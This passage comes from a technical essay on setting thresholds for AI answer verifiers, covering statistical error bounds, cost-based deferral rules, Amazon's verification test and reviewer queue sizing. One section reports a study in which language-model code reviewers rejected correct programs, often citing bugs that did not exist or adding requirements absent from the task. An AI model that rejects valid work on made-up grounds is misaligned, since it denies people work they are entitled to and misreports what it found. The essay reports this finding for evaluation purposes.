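The simplest way to choose a threshold is to label a sample of answers and take the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the limit. Phillips and colleagues set their thresholds this way. In their biomedical example, with strict limits and entropy-based scores, the error rate on new questions was well above the limit. One cause is a poor score, and another is luck, because a threshold can meet the limit when the sample happens to contain few errors.

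To allow for luck, a company can use an upper confidence bound in place of the observed rate. Suppose it wants at most a share α of approved answers to be wrong, and accepts a probability δ of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. At a given threshold, the verifier approves k of the labelled answers, and e of those are wrong. The company finds the error rate U at which e or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

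P(Binomial(k, U) ≤ e) = δ

U is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The threshold passes if U is no higher than α. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates such a bound at each threshold and keeps the loosest threshold that passes.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies. A company can divide δ among the thresholds, which makes each test stricter, or it can choose a threshold on one labelled set and test only that threshold on another. The paper applies both to a verifier that translates mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The guarantee covers the whole process, including the translation, provided nobody changes any part of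 it afterwards. A guarantee of this kind would cover the translation in Amazon's system, which the solver's proof does not.

Conformal risk control also sets a threshold from labelled data, but its standard form guarantees the average result. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning roughly that new answers come from the same mix as the labelled ones. It also needs an error measure that cannot rise as the threshold tightens. Soundness meets this requirement, because tightening the threshold can only remove wrong approvals, and the total they are measured against stays fixed. The error rate among approved answers can rise, because tightening the threshold may remove correct approvals too. If 5 of 100 approved answers are wrong and a tighter threshold removes 20 correct ones, that rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. For this reason, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*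 (2026) concludes that the standard theorem does not apply directly to errors among accepted answers, and offers an approximate guarantee for large samples.

Other researchers have adapted the method. *SCOPE* (2026), which covers language models that judge pairs of responses, limits the ratio of expected wrong acceptances to expected acceptances. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) controls the same ratio and points out that a reliable ranking of answers does not by itself control the error rate. Both guarantees average over all the labelled samples that a company might have drawn. An airline draws one sample and uses the resulting threshold for months, so a guarantee that this particular threshold is probably safe would be more useful to it.

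### How many labelled answers a 1% limit takes

Suppose an airline wants 95% confidence that no more than 1% of approved answers are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in k approved answers would be 0.99 to the power k, which falls below 5% when k reaches 299. The airline therefore needs 299 approved answers with no errors. At Amazon's approval rate of 10.6%, that means labelling about 2,800 answers. If the airline has already chosen a threshold, it can run 2,800 answers through the verifier and label only the approved ones.

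A single error raises the requirement to 473 approved answers, or about 4,500 answers in total. Dividing the 5% among 20 candidate thresholds raises the original requirement from 299 to 597. A good verifier with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would usually fail the original test, because it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 approvals.

A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would produce 2,800 answers in a few hours. One that answers 100 a day would need four weeks, and its policy or chatbot might change in the meantime.

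The same reasoning gives a margin of error for Amazon's result, calculated here from the published counts rather than taken from An and colleagues. With 10 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals is about 1.0%. Soundness could therefore be as low as 99.0%, almost exactly the target. Of the 179 approved answers, 10 were wrong, so the upper bound on the error rate among approved answers is about 9%, or one in 11.

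Both bounds assume that every decision is independent, but each verifier judged each of the test's 563 items three times. The 10 false approvals could come from as few as four items. If judging an item again added no information, the test would amount to 563 decisions with three or four false approvals, and the bound on wrong approvals would be about 1.4% or 1.6%. The items also came from 59 policy documents, so one badly translated rule could affect several items. Amazon's test is consistent with 99% soundness but does not establish it with 95% confidence.

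### What the guarantees achieved in tests

A limit on the error rate among approved answers can force a company to withhold many answers, however good its verifier is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a share μ of the chatbot's answers is wrong and the limit is α, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. In Amazon's test, 33% of answers were wrong, so even a perfect verifier would have to withhold 32% of all answers to meet a 1% limit. Amazon's verifier withheld 89%, and 5.6% of the rest were still wrong.

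Kotte then tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, using six models and limits between 5% and 20%. The most successful of three statistical methods found a threshold that passed in 80 combinations, or 11%. None of the 80 thresholds exceeded its error limit on the test data, and across five repeats with different random splits, only 1 of 409 did. Success depended heavily on the base rate of errors. Models extracting structured records were wrong about 3% of the time and passed without withholding any answers. On one set of open questions, models got 80% wrong, and no threshold passed even at the 20% limit.

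Small samples make it harder to find a threshold that passes. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, used seven models and about 37,000 automatically graded solutions to school mathematics problems, but allowed only 67 to 158 labelled problems per model for choosing a threshold. The error limit was three quarters of each model's error rate, so about half of the weakest model's accepted solutions could still be wrong. On average, the standard method found a passing threshold in only 10% of repeated draws and accepted 5% of solutions. A method that fixes its candidate thresholds in advance, and skips those with too few answers to pass, raised these figures to 28% and 16%. At a 5% error limit, the standard method accepted fewer than 0.1% of solutions, whichever score it used.

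Balaji also identifies a weakness in the guarantee. A 90% guarantee means that at most 10% of labelled samples lead to a threshold that breaks the limit. Samples that lead to no threshold count as successes, because a system that approves nothing makes no wrong approvals. If only 5% of samples produced a threshold, all of those thresholds could break the limit and the guarantee would still hold. In one simulated setting, 0.4% of samples produced a threshold, and 69% of those thresholds broke the limit. Most broke it only slightly, with error rates typically 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms. A company should therefore ask how often the procedure finds a threshold before relying on one.

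More labels help only if the score is good. In simulations, Balaji measured a score by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. At 76%, the improved method needed about 500 labelled problems to accept half of all solutions, while at 66%, even 3,000 were not enough.

### Changing questions and adaptive use

All these guarantees assume that future answers resemble the labelled ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded its 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in also failed in 14 of 16, at every adjustment speed he tried. Balaji moved thresholds from school mathematics to six other reasoning benchmarks. Accepted solutions exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none where it was easier. Their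 error rate was typically 94% of the new task's overall rate, so the verifier barely reduced errors. An airline could face the same problem during a strike, when passengers suddenly ask about rules that hardly appeared in the labelled sample.

A limit on the average error rate can hide problems even when the questions stay the same. Suppose an airline approves 900 answers about baggage with no errors and 100 answers about refunds with 10 errors. The overall error rate is 1%, but a passenger asking about a refund has a 10% chance of being misled. To protect her, the airline would need a separate limit for refund questions and at least 299 approved refund answers to test it.

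Continuous monitoring can help if the company finds out whether enough of the answers were correct. Kotte tested a monitor that released answers only while the accumulated evidence supported the limit, and it stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. But the monitor received results for every answer, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that a method that receives results only for released answers cannot guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes unless it releases none. In a customer service department, agents usually look at the deferred answers and nobody checks the approved ones. The department would have to check approved answers as well to run a monitor like this.

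*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses a model that changes while in use. Its example is a hospital that updates its chatbot every week and has a contract allowing at most 5% of released answers to fail a check. A threshold set before an update may not suit the model after it. The method continuously tests several thresholds, each with a running score that grows when released answers pass the check and shrinks when they fail, and uses the loosest threshold whose score is high enough. In tests on 480 simulated streams of questions and several other sets, the method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee throughout and never stopped releasing answers altogether.

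The guarantee holds only if the error rate rises or stays level as the threshold loosens and the model doesn't drift too far between resets. Even then, the bound allows some excess over 5%, which shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. Khosravi and Huo define an error as an answer that fails an automatic check, such as a rule about drug dosage. Wrong answers that pass the check aren't counted, so a company using this method would still need people to measure how often the check is wrong.

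A guarantee can also fail because the company uses the verifier to choose answers. Balaji had models write up to 32 solutions to each problem and keep the one with the highest score. This favours solutions that look good to the verifier, whether or not they are correct. For three of the four combinations of model and score that accepted enough solutions to measure, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the limit. Setting the threshold on solutions selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions. Rewriting an answer until the verifier approves it creates a similar bias, so a company that follows AWS's advice and allows two to five rounds of rewriting would need to set its threshold on answers that have gone through the same rounds.

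## The case for weighing the costs of the two errors

An airline that limits errors to 1% of its approved answers has to explain why it chose 1% and not 5%. Using decision theory, it can derive the limit from the harm done when the verifier approves a wrong answer and the expense of sending an answer to a human.

### Chow's rule

The idea of weighing the costs of errors comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the devices made some characters hard to recognise, and a machine could reject a doubtful one instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, weighted each outcome by its consequences and derived the system with the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962) describes a simple set of weights in which a misread character costs the most, a rejected one costs less, and a correctly read one costs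 nothing.

A chatbot's answers fit the same scheme. Let F be the cost of a false approval, D the cost of a deferral, and p the probability that a particular answer is correct. Deferring the answer costs D. Approving it costs F if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Approving is no more expensive than deferring when

(1 − p)F ≤ D

Rearranging this gives Chow's rule:

p ≥ 1 − D/F

Suppose an agent's time costs the airline $5 for each deferred answer, and a wrong answer about refunds costs it $500 on average. The airline should approve an answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be correct. At 98%, approving would cost $10 on average, twice as much as asking an agent. This assumes that the agent is always right and that the passenger loses nothing by waiting, and both assumptions favour deferral.

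The threshold can differ from one question to the next. If a wrong answer about the size of a cabin bag costs only $20, a 75% probability that the answer is correct is enough. This mistake and a wrong promise of a refund count equally in soundness and precision.

Amazon's verifier returns a finding rather than a probability, but that alone does not rule out using Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on. The difficulty is determining the side correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of data, which improved results on remote-sensing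 images.

Exact probabilities would also save a company most of the work of labelling answers. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Loosening a threshold slightly releases answers whose chance of being wrong is almost exactly the maximum the threshold allows, so a company could add up the expected errors step by step without checking any answers. If the probabilities understated the chance of error, the calculated error rate would be too low.

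### A cost threshold and an error limit

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with a limit on the error rate among accepted predictions. They prove that under both approaches, the best system estimates the risk of each prediction, accepts the prediction if the risk is below a threshold and rejects it if the risk is above.

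A limit on the error rate can lead to a different threshold from Chow's rule, because the limit applies to the average across approved answers. Suppose 900 answers each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and another 100 each have a 5% chance. If the airline approved all 1,000, it would expect 9.5 errors, which is within a 1% limit. But if deferring an answer costs $5 and approving a wrong one costs $500, approving one of the riskier answers costs $25 on average, five times as much as deferring it. Under Chow's rule, the airline would send those 100 answers to agents.

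### Confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose giving the chatbot itself a similar threshold. They argue that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, a correct answer scores a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing.

Their remedy is to add an instruction to each question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. For t = 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

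This scoring is Chow's rule with costs measured in units of D. Compared with deferring, approving a correct answer saves D, and approving a wrong one loses F − D. Dividing both by D gives a gain of 1 and a loss of F/D − 1, which equals t/(1 − t) when t is 1 − D/F. For the airline, where deferring costs $5 and approving a wrong answer costs $500, the target t is 99% and the penalty is 99 points.

Models may set a much lower threshold when nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, answered unless its confidence fell below about 38.6%. By Chow's rule, that threshold would suit a service in which a wrong answer was only 1.6 times as bad as declining to answer. Training a model to follow a stated target has also been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*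 (2026) reports that an earlier training method did not make models behave differently at different targets, and presents a new one meant to fix this.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They are designing benchmarks for models with many uses, whereas a single airline knows its application and customers, so it has a better chance of estimating the harm.

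### Comparing verifiers on Amazon's counts

To compare whole verifiers, a company can add up F for every false approval and D for every deferral. Only the ratio of the two affects the ranking, so it is simpler to count everything in deferrals. If a false approval costs as much as c deferrals, then:

total cost = c × false approvals + deferrals

The table applies this to the 1,689 decisions in Amazon's main test, assuming that every unapproved answer goes to a human without revision. An and colleagues do not make this comparison, so all the costs and break-even ratios below are calculated here from their published counts.

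| Method | False approvals | Deferrals | Cost if c = 5 | Cost if c = 10 | Cost if c = 15 | Cost if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 558 | 0 | 2,790 | 5,580 | 8,370 | 55,800 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 595 | 1,185 | 1,775 | 2,365 | 12,395 |
| Judge with extended thinking | 49 | 1,018 | 1,263 | 1,508 | 1,753 | 5,918 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, strictest setting | 10 | 1,510 | 1,560 | 1,610 | 1,660 | 2,510 |
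| LINC | 1 | 1,613 | 1,618 | 1,623 | 1,628 | 1,713 |
| Defer everything | 0 | 1,689 | 1,689 | 1,689 | 1,689 | 1,689 |

Compared with deferring every answer, the strictest setting of Automated Reasoning checks avoids 179 deferrals and makes 10 false approvals. It therefore saves money only if a false approval costs less than 17.9 deferrals, or about $90 for an airline that pays $5 per deferral. This break-even ratio is one divided by the share of approved answers that are wrong, so you can calculate it from precision alone.

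The judge makes 39 more false approvals than Amazon's strictest setting but 492 fewer deferrals, so the strictest setting is better than the judge only if a false approval is more than 12.6 times as bad as a deferral. LINC makes 9 fewer false approvals than the strictest setting but 103 more deferrals, so the strictest setting is better than LINC only if a false approval is less than 11.4 times as bad as a deferral. These conditions can't both hold, so on these counts the strictest setting is never the best of the three.

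A company that sent a random 19% of answers to the judge and the rest to LINC could expect 10 false approvals and about 1,501 deferrals. Amazon's strictest setting has the same number of false approvals and about nine more deferrals.

Among all the methods in the test, together with approving everything and deferring everything, the cheapest choice depends on the cost of a false approval as follows:

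| Cost of a false approval, in deferrals | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Approve everything |
| 1.4 to 6.1 | SelfCheckGPT |
| 6.1 to 12.4 | Judge with extended thinking |
| 12.4 to 76 | LINC |
| Above 76 | Defer everything |

If a deferral costs $5 and a false approval costs $500, the airline would do best to have agents answer every question. On these counts, a model that rarely makes a prediction can be the cheapest one available, although Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, consider such a model inadequate for practical use. LINC approves only 4.5% of answers, and even where it is the cheapest choice, it costs at most 4% less than deferring everything. Running a verifier could easily use up that saving.

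### How much the ranking depends on the test

The gap between Amazon's strictest setting and the two alternatives is small. If one of its 10 false approvals had been a deferral, it would have been the best of the three when a false approval is 12.3 to 12.8 times as bad as a deferral. LINC is better than deferring everything until a false approval is 76 times as bad as a deferral, and a second false approval would have cut that break-even ratio to 38. The same ratio for Amazon's strictest setting is 17.9, with a 90% confidence interval from about 11 to 33. The true uncertainty is larger because each item was judged three times.

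A third of the answers in the test were also wrong by design. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time, and the verifier kept the same recall r and false-approval rate f, the break-even ratio against deferring everything would be:

vr / ((1 − v)f) + 1 = (0.95 × 0.149) / (0.05 × 0.0179) + 1 ≈ 159

Here v is the base rate of correct answers. Out of every 1,000 answers, the verifier would approve about 142 correct ones and fewer than one wrong one. Using it would save money as long as a false approval cost less than 159 times as much as a deferral, so the same airline would now have a reason to use it.

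But the judge would be a better choice for this airline. At a 95% base rate, 1,000 answers would cost about $4,560 with the judge, $4,730 with either LINC or Amazon's strictest setting, and $5,000 if agents handled everything. The judge's soundness would be 99.6%, although it missed the 99% target in Amazon's test. Amazon's strictest setting would still never be the cheapest of the three, because it would be cheaper than the judge only if approving a wrong answer cost more than 110 deferrals, and cheaper than LINC only if it cost less than 99. Changing the base rate raises or lowers all the break-even ratios but keeps them in the same order if each verifier's two rates stay the same, which they may not.

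The policy models in the main test were also unvetted. On Ryanair's refund policy, 2 of the 13 approvals before vetting were wrong, so the break-even ratio was 6.5. None of the 20 approvals after vetting were wrong. If that error rate held, the verifier would beat deferring everything, however heavily a false approval is weighted. But 20 approvals are too few to establish this, since the 95% upper bound on their error rate is about 14%, which would put the break-even ratio at about 7. An and colleagues did not report results for LINC or the judge on the Ryanair policy, so it is unknown whether vetting changes the ranking.

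### When a stricter check only exchanges one error for the other

Using three translations instead of one removed 17 of Amazon's false approvals and added 165 deferrals, or nearly 10 deferrals for each false approval avoided. If a false approval costs a company as much as 8 deferrals, the company would lose money by choosing the stricter setting.

Stricter checking of computer code can do even more harm. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy version. The models had to say, without running each program, whether it met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

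On the MBPP benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when asked for only a yes or no. When also asked for an explanation, it accepted no buggy programs. With the longest prompt, it accepted almost none, but it rejected 451 correct programs. If it accepted none, the longest prompt caused 286 more rejections than the yes-or-no prompt, 267 of them of correct programs. That is about 15 extra rejections for each additional buggy program it caught.

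Half of the programs in this test were buggy by design. If 95% of them had been correct, and GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates, there would have been about 268 extra rejections for each buggy program caught. As the work being checked gets better, a stricter check has more correct answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to catch, so it rejects more correct answers for each wrong one it catches.

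The models often seem to have invented the faults they reported. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that the five models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the explanation cited a logic error that did not exist, and another 14% added a requirement that was not in the task. Asking for a corrected program seems to have increased the number of wrong rejections. GPT-4o rejected 74% of the correct MBPP programs when it had to explain its verdict, and 88% when it also had to supply a correction.

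Longer prompts did not always make models stricter. When Mistral Small had to explain its verdicts on another benchmark, its false acceptances rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its false rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1%. Jin and Chen conclude that the best prompt depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A team that cannot tolerate bugs may accept many false rejections, while one that wants to avoid unnecessary rework should choose a more lenient prompt.

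New evidence worked better than stricter instructions. When a model rejected a program and proposed a correction, Jin and Chen ran both versions through tests and overturned the rejection if the original behaved correctly. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its false acceptance rate rose only from 0% to 0.4%. This meant accepting about 250 more correct programs and two more buggy ones. An airline can't test an answer about a refund by running it as a program, but vetting also brings in new information, and it had a similar effect on Amazon's verifier.

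### The reply from soundness

People who put soundness first can object that nobody knows F. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 wrong answers about refunds cost the airline $200 each, and the other leads to a $300,000 lawsuit. The average cost is about $500. If one in 300 led to a lawsuit instead, the average would be about $1,200, and Chow's rule would raise the threshold from 99% to 99.6%. To tell these two situations apart, the airline would need cost records for hundreds or thousands of wrong answers, and a careful company will not have given that many.

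Some harms are also hard to express in money. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of rejection is difficult to define when it is measured in different physical units from the cost of an error. A hospital, for example, would have to decide how many minutes of a nurse's time to spend to prevent one wrong answer about a drug. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the need to know the costs by limiting how many cases the system may reject.

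A fixed ceiling is also easier to audit. An auditor can check a sample of answers, count the false approvals and compare the result with a 99% soundness target. With a cost threshold, the auditor can still test whether answers approved at a 99% threshold are that reliable, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across confidence targets. But the auditor must also decide whether $500 was a reasonable estimate, and a company that wants to approve more answers has an incentive to make its estimate low.

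These objections are weaker against break-even ratios, because a company can use such a ratio without knowing F exactly. An airline may not know whether a wrong refund answer costs $500 or $1,200 but still be sure it costs more than $90. That is enough to rule out Amazon's strictest setting for a chatbot as unreliable as the one in the test, at least if nobody revises the answers.

A ceiling also implies a cost. On the test's counts, Amazon's strictest setting makes more financial sense than either the judge or deferring everything only if a false approval costs between 12.6 and 17.9 times as much as a deferral. A company that estimated the ratio at close to 100 would lose money on the approvals in this test, even though the verifier met its 99% soundness target.

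## The case for starting from review capacity

An airline that prices every deferral at $5 assumes that an agent will be free to take it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise most research on deferral for making this assumption, because a company usually has a fixed team and can't buy human attention one case at a time. When the team is busy, each extra deferral delays the ones behind it, so its cost depends on the length of the queue. People who start from review capacity work out how many answers their staff can read properly, then look for a verifier that defers no more than that.

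### How many reviewers a deferral rate needs

The workload is simple to calculate:

review hours = answers × deferral rate × minutes per review / 60

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, a review takes 3 minutes, and each reviewer can spend 6 hours a day on reviews. On real company policies, An and colleagues' verifier left 91% of answers unapproved before revision and 54% after three rounds. If all of those went to people, the airline would need the following staff:

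| | Deferral rate | Review hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, people check everything | 100% | 500 | 84 |
| Verifier without revision | 91% | 455 | 76 |
| Verifier with three rounds of revision | 54% | 270 | 45 |

Without revision, the verifier saves 8 reviewers out of 84. The 3 minutes is an assumption, and it may be too low for the answers the verifier holds back, since these could be harder than average. But a finding that points to the relevant rule could save the reviewer some time.

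A company with a fixed team can use the formula to calculate what share of answers it can defer. If the airline has 30 reviewers who together work 180 hours a day, they can review 3,600 answers, so the airline can defer at most 36%. In Amazon's main test, SelfCheckGPT deferred 35% of answers before any revision, the judge with extended thinking 60%, and Automated Reasoning checks at the strictest setting 89%. Only SelfCheckGPT would stay within the airline's limit, and it wrongly approved 7% of all answers.

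Capacity can therefore rule out verifiers, but it can't show that the remaining ones are good enough. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that a company look for a threshold that meets its error limits and also keeps reviews within the share its staff can handle. If no threshold does both, the system does not qualify to run unattended, and the company may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The proposal is theoretical, with no measurements. It would be demanding for the airline with 30 reviewers, because by Kotte's formula even a perfect verifier would have to withhold 32% of the answers in Amazon's test to keep errors among approved answers to 1%.

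### Why a team needs slack

With 45 reviewers, the airline would have exactly 270 hours of work a day and 270 hours of reviewing time. Utilisation would be 100%, which is too high. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, write the condition for a stable queue in terms of the deferral rate:

utilisation = (answers per hour × deferral rate) / (reviewers × reviews per hour) < 1

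If incoming work takes up 100% of the team's review capacity, the team can keep up only if that work arrives perfectly evenly. In practice, reviewers sit idle in quiet spells and can't make up the lost time in busy ones, so the queue tends to grow without limit.

Queues become long well before utilisation reaches 100%. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result for a single reviewer whose work arrives at random:

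mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

Here ρ is utilisation, and c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. When review times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short reviews and a few long ones, c² is 1.

If a small service's chatbot gives about 33 answers an hour and the deferral rate is 54%, its one reviewer receives 18 an hour. The reviewer can handle 20, so utilisation is 0.90. An answer waits 27 minutes on average and takes 3 minutes to review, or 30 minutes in total. If the deferral rate rises to 57%, utilisation rises to 0.95 and the total time doubles to 60 minutes. A slightly stricter threshold or a small change in the questions could easily cause such a rise.

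The wait also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 3 minutes, the average wait at 0.90 utilization would be 13.5 minutes instead of 27. If a few difficult cases raised c² to 3, it would be 54 minutes, even with the same amount of work arriving each day.

Larger teams cope much better, because an answer can go to whichever reviewer is free. The usual model for them is Erlang C, which Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, applies to AI systems that refer decisions to people. If λ deferrals arrive each hour and each of c reviewers handles μ an hour, then:

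mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

P(wait) is the probability that every reviewer is busy when an answer arrives. With a = λ/μ, the average number of reviewers the work would occupy, it is

P(wait) = X / (X + Σ aᵏ/k!), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × 1/(1 − a/c)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to c − 1. The model assumes random arrivals at a steady average rate and exponential review times.

If the airline's 10,000 answers arrive during the six hours when all the reviewers are working, a 54% deferral rate produces 900 deferrals an hour, and each reviewer handles 20 an hour.

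| Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | – | Grows without limit |
| 46 | 97.8% | 83% | 2.5 minutes |
| 47 | 95.7% | 69% | 1 minute |
| 50 | 90.0% | 36% | 13 seconds |

At 90% utilisation, customers wait 27 minutes for the lone reviewer and 13 seconds for this team. But a big team's waits rise more abruptly as it nears capacity. If the deferral rate rose to 57%, a team of 47 could no longer keep up, while a team of 50 would have an average wait of about 45 seconds.

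These short waits depend on steady traffic, which an airline doesn't have. Suppose a storm doubles deferrals to 1,800 for one hour. Fifty reviewers handle 1,000 of them and fall 800 behind. Once traffic returns to normal, they have time for only 100 extra reviews an hour, so catching up takes eight hours, more than a full day of reviewing.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) reports how far the share of events sent to human review can rise above its average. On one set of transactions, the share averaged 24.1% but exceeded a 30% limit in 8.8% of periods. On another, it averaged 46.0% and exceeded a 50% limit in 40.8% of periods. In the worst 5% of periods, every event needed review. A company that plans for the average deferral rate may therefore be short of reviewers on many days. The study counted reviews and did not model shifts or waiting times.

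### Deferral rules that respond to the queue

If the cost of a deferral changes with the queue, the best threshold should change too. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents an early model of this kind for social media posts. Its algorithm decides what to do with a post, whether to send it to reviewers, and in what order reviewers see the posts. It also learns from the reviewers' verdicts, which arrive late when the queue is long. Three papers from 2026 develop the idea further.

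Wang and Rachev assume that each task arrives with a risk score, that the AI alternates between reliable and unreliable periods, and that reviewers are always right. The best policy sends a task to a reviewer when

expected cost of automating ≥ review fee + extra delay cost to everyone else

As the backlog grows, delay does more harm, so the policy automates tasks that it would have sent for review on a quiet day. When the AI becomes unreliable, the policy should send more tasks to people, but only if the added risk from automating outweighs the added harm from delay, because unreliable periods also make the queue longer.

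They also prove that no policy works beyond a certain limit. If a company sets a maximum level of risk for automated tasks, people must review every task above it. When this work exceeds the reviewers' capacity on average, the company must either break its safety limit or let the queue grow forever. For example, an airline might need to defer 40% of answers most of the time, and 90% during the quarter of the year when its chatbot is adjusting to new rules. The average is 52.5%, or 262.5 hours of review a day, so 45 reviewers would just be enough over the year, though the backlog would grow by 180 hours on each day at 90%.

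Wang and Rachev tested their policy in a simulation of content moderation, with 10 posts arriving each minute and five reviewers who each handle 1.2 a minute:

| | Fixed threshold | Responds to the queue only | Responds to queue and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe errors | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

The 55% saving is less impressive than it looks. An average queue of 0.22 means the reviewers had almost nothing to do under the fixed threshold, although the paper attributes massive queues to that policy. If the costs are per minute, as the published parameters suggest, a fixed threshold that sent the riskiest 40% of posts to reviewers would cost about 24, less than the supposedly optimal policy does. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, but five times 1.2 is 6. The mathematical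 argument for a changing threshold doesn't depend on the simulation, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot whose accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at the start. It assumes that experts are always right and limits the length of the queue. Its rule has the same form as Chow's, except that the penalty for a deferral includes the future delay it causes as well as the review itself, so the threshold falls as the backlog grows. When the queue is full, the system releases every answer.

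In the tests, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If reviewers were instantly available, the system would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct. When the system accounts for the queue, that threshold is at most 69%, even when no questions are waiting.

The system learns only from the answers it defers, since nobody checks the others. If it overestimates the accuracy of answers at some confidence level early on, it stops deferring them and never gets the data to correct the estimate. The algorithm guards against this by using a low estimate of accuracy until it has enough evidence, so deferrals will probably be most frequent just after launch.

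Saketos and colleagues ran the algorithm on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They measured confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On the medical questions, the larger of two small models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 agreed. A policy that trusted agreement without correcting for such errors had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best version of the algorithm. On the mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide, the policy did about as well as the algorithm's standard version.

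Bartolucci and Vivo look at what happens when mistakes come back. In their model, a human checks an AI draft, some errors escape, and each of these later creates more work for the same team. AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks and

review time + (chance of an escaped error × time to fix it) < time to do the task by hand

This condition can change which verifier needs the fewest staff. Based on the counts from Amazon's test, 10,000 answers would produce 447 hours of reviews at the strictest setting and 176 hours with SelfCheckGPT. But SelfCheckGPT would approve about 700 wrong answers, compared with 59 at the strictest setting. If every wrong approval led to a complaint that took 30 minutes to resolve, the strictest setting would require 477 hours in total and SelfCheckGPT 525, which is more than having people check everything. The two would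 require equal staff time if each wrong approval created about 25 minutes of later work. Many customers who receive a wrong answer never complain, so the actual average could be much lower, but those customers would still be harmed.

### What to do when the queue is full

Releasing more answers is the quickest response, but it increases false approvals. Singh and colleagues suggest loosening the error allowance until deferrals fit the review budget. Amazon's verifier could do something similar by requiring one translation instead of three. On 10,000 answers like those in its test, that would save about 49 hours of review, or the work of eight reviewers, and add about 100 false approvals. People who put soundness first would object that the airline would lower its standards during a strike or a storm, when wrong advice may do the most damage.

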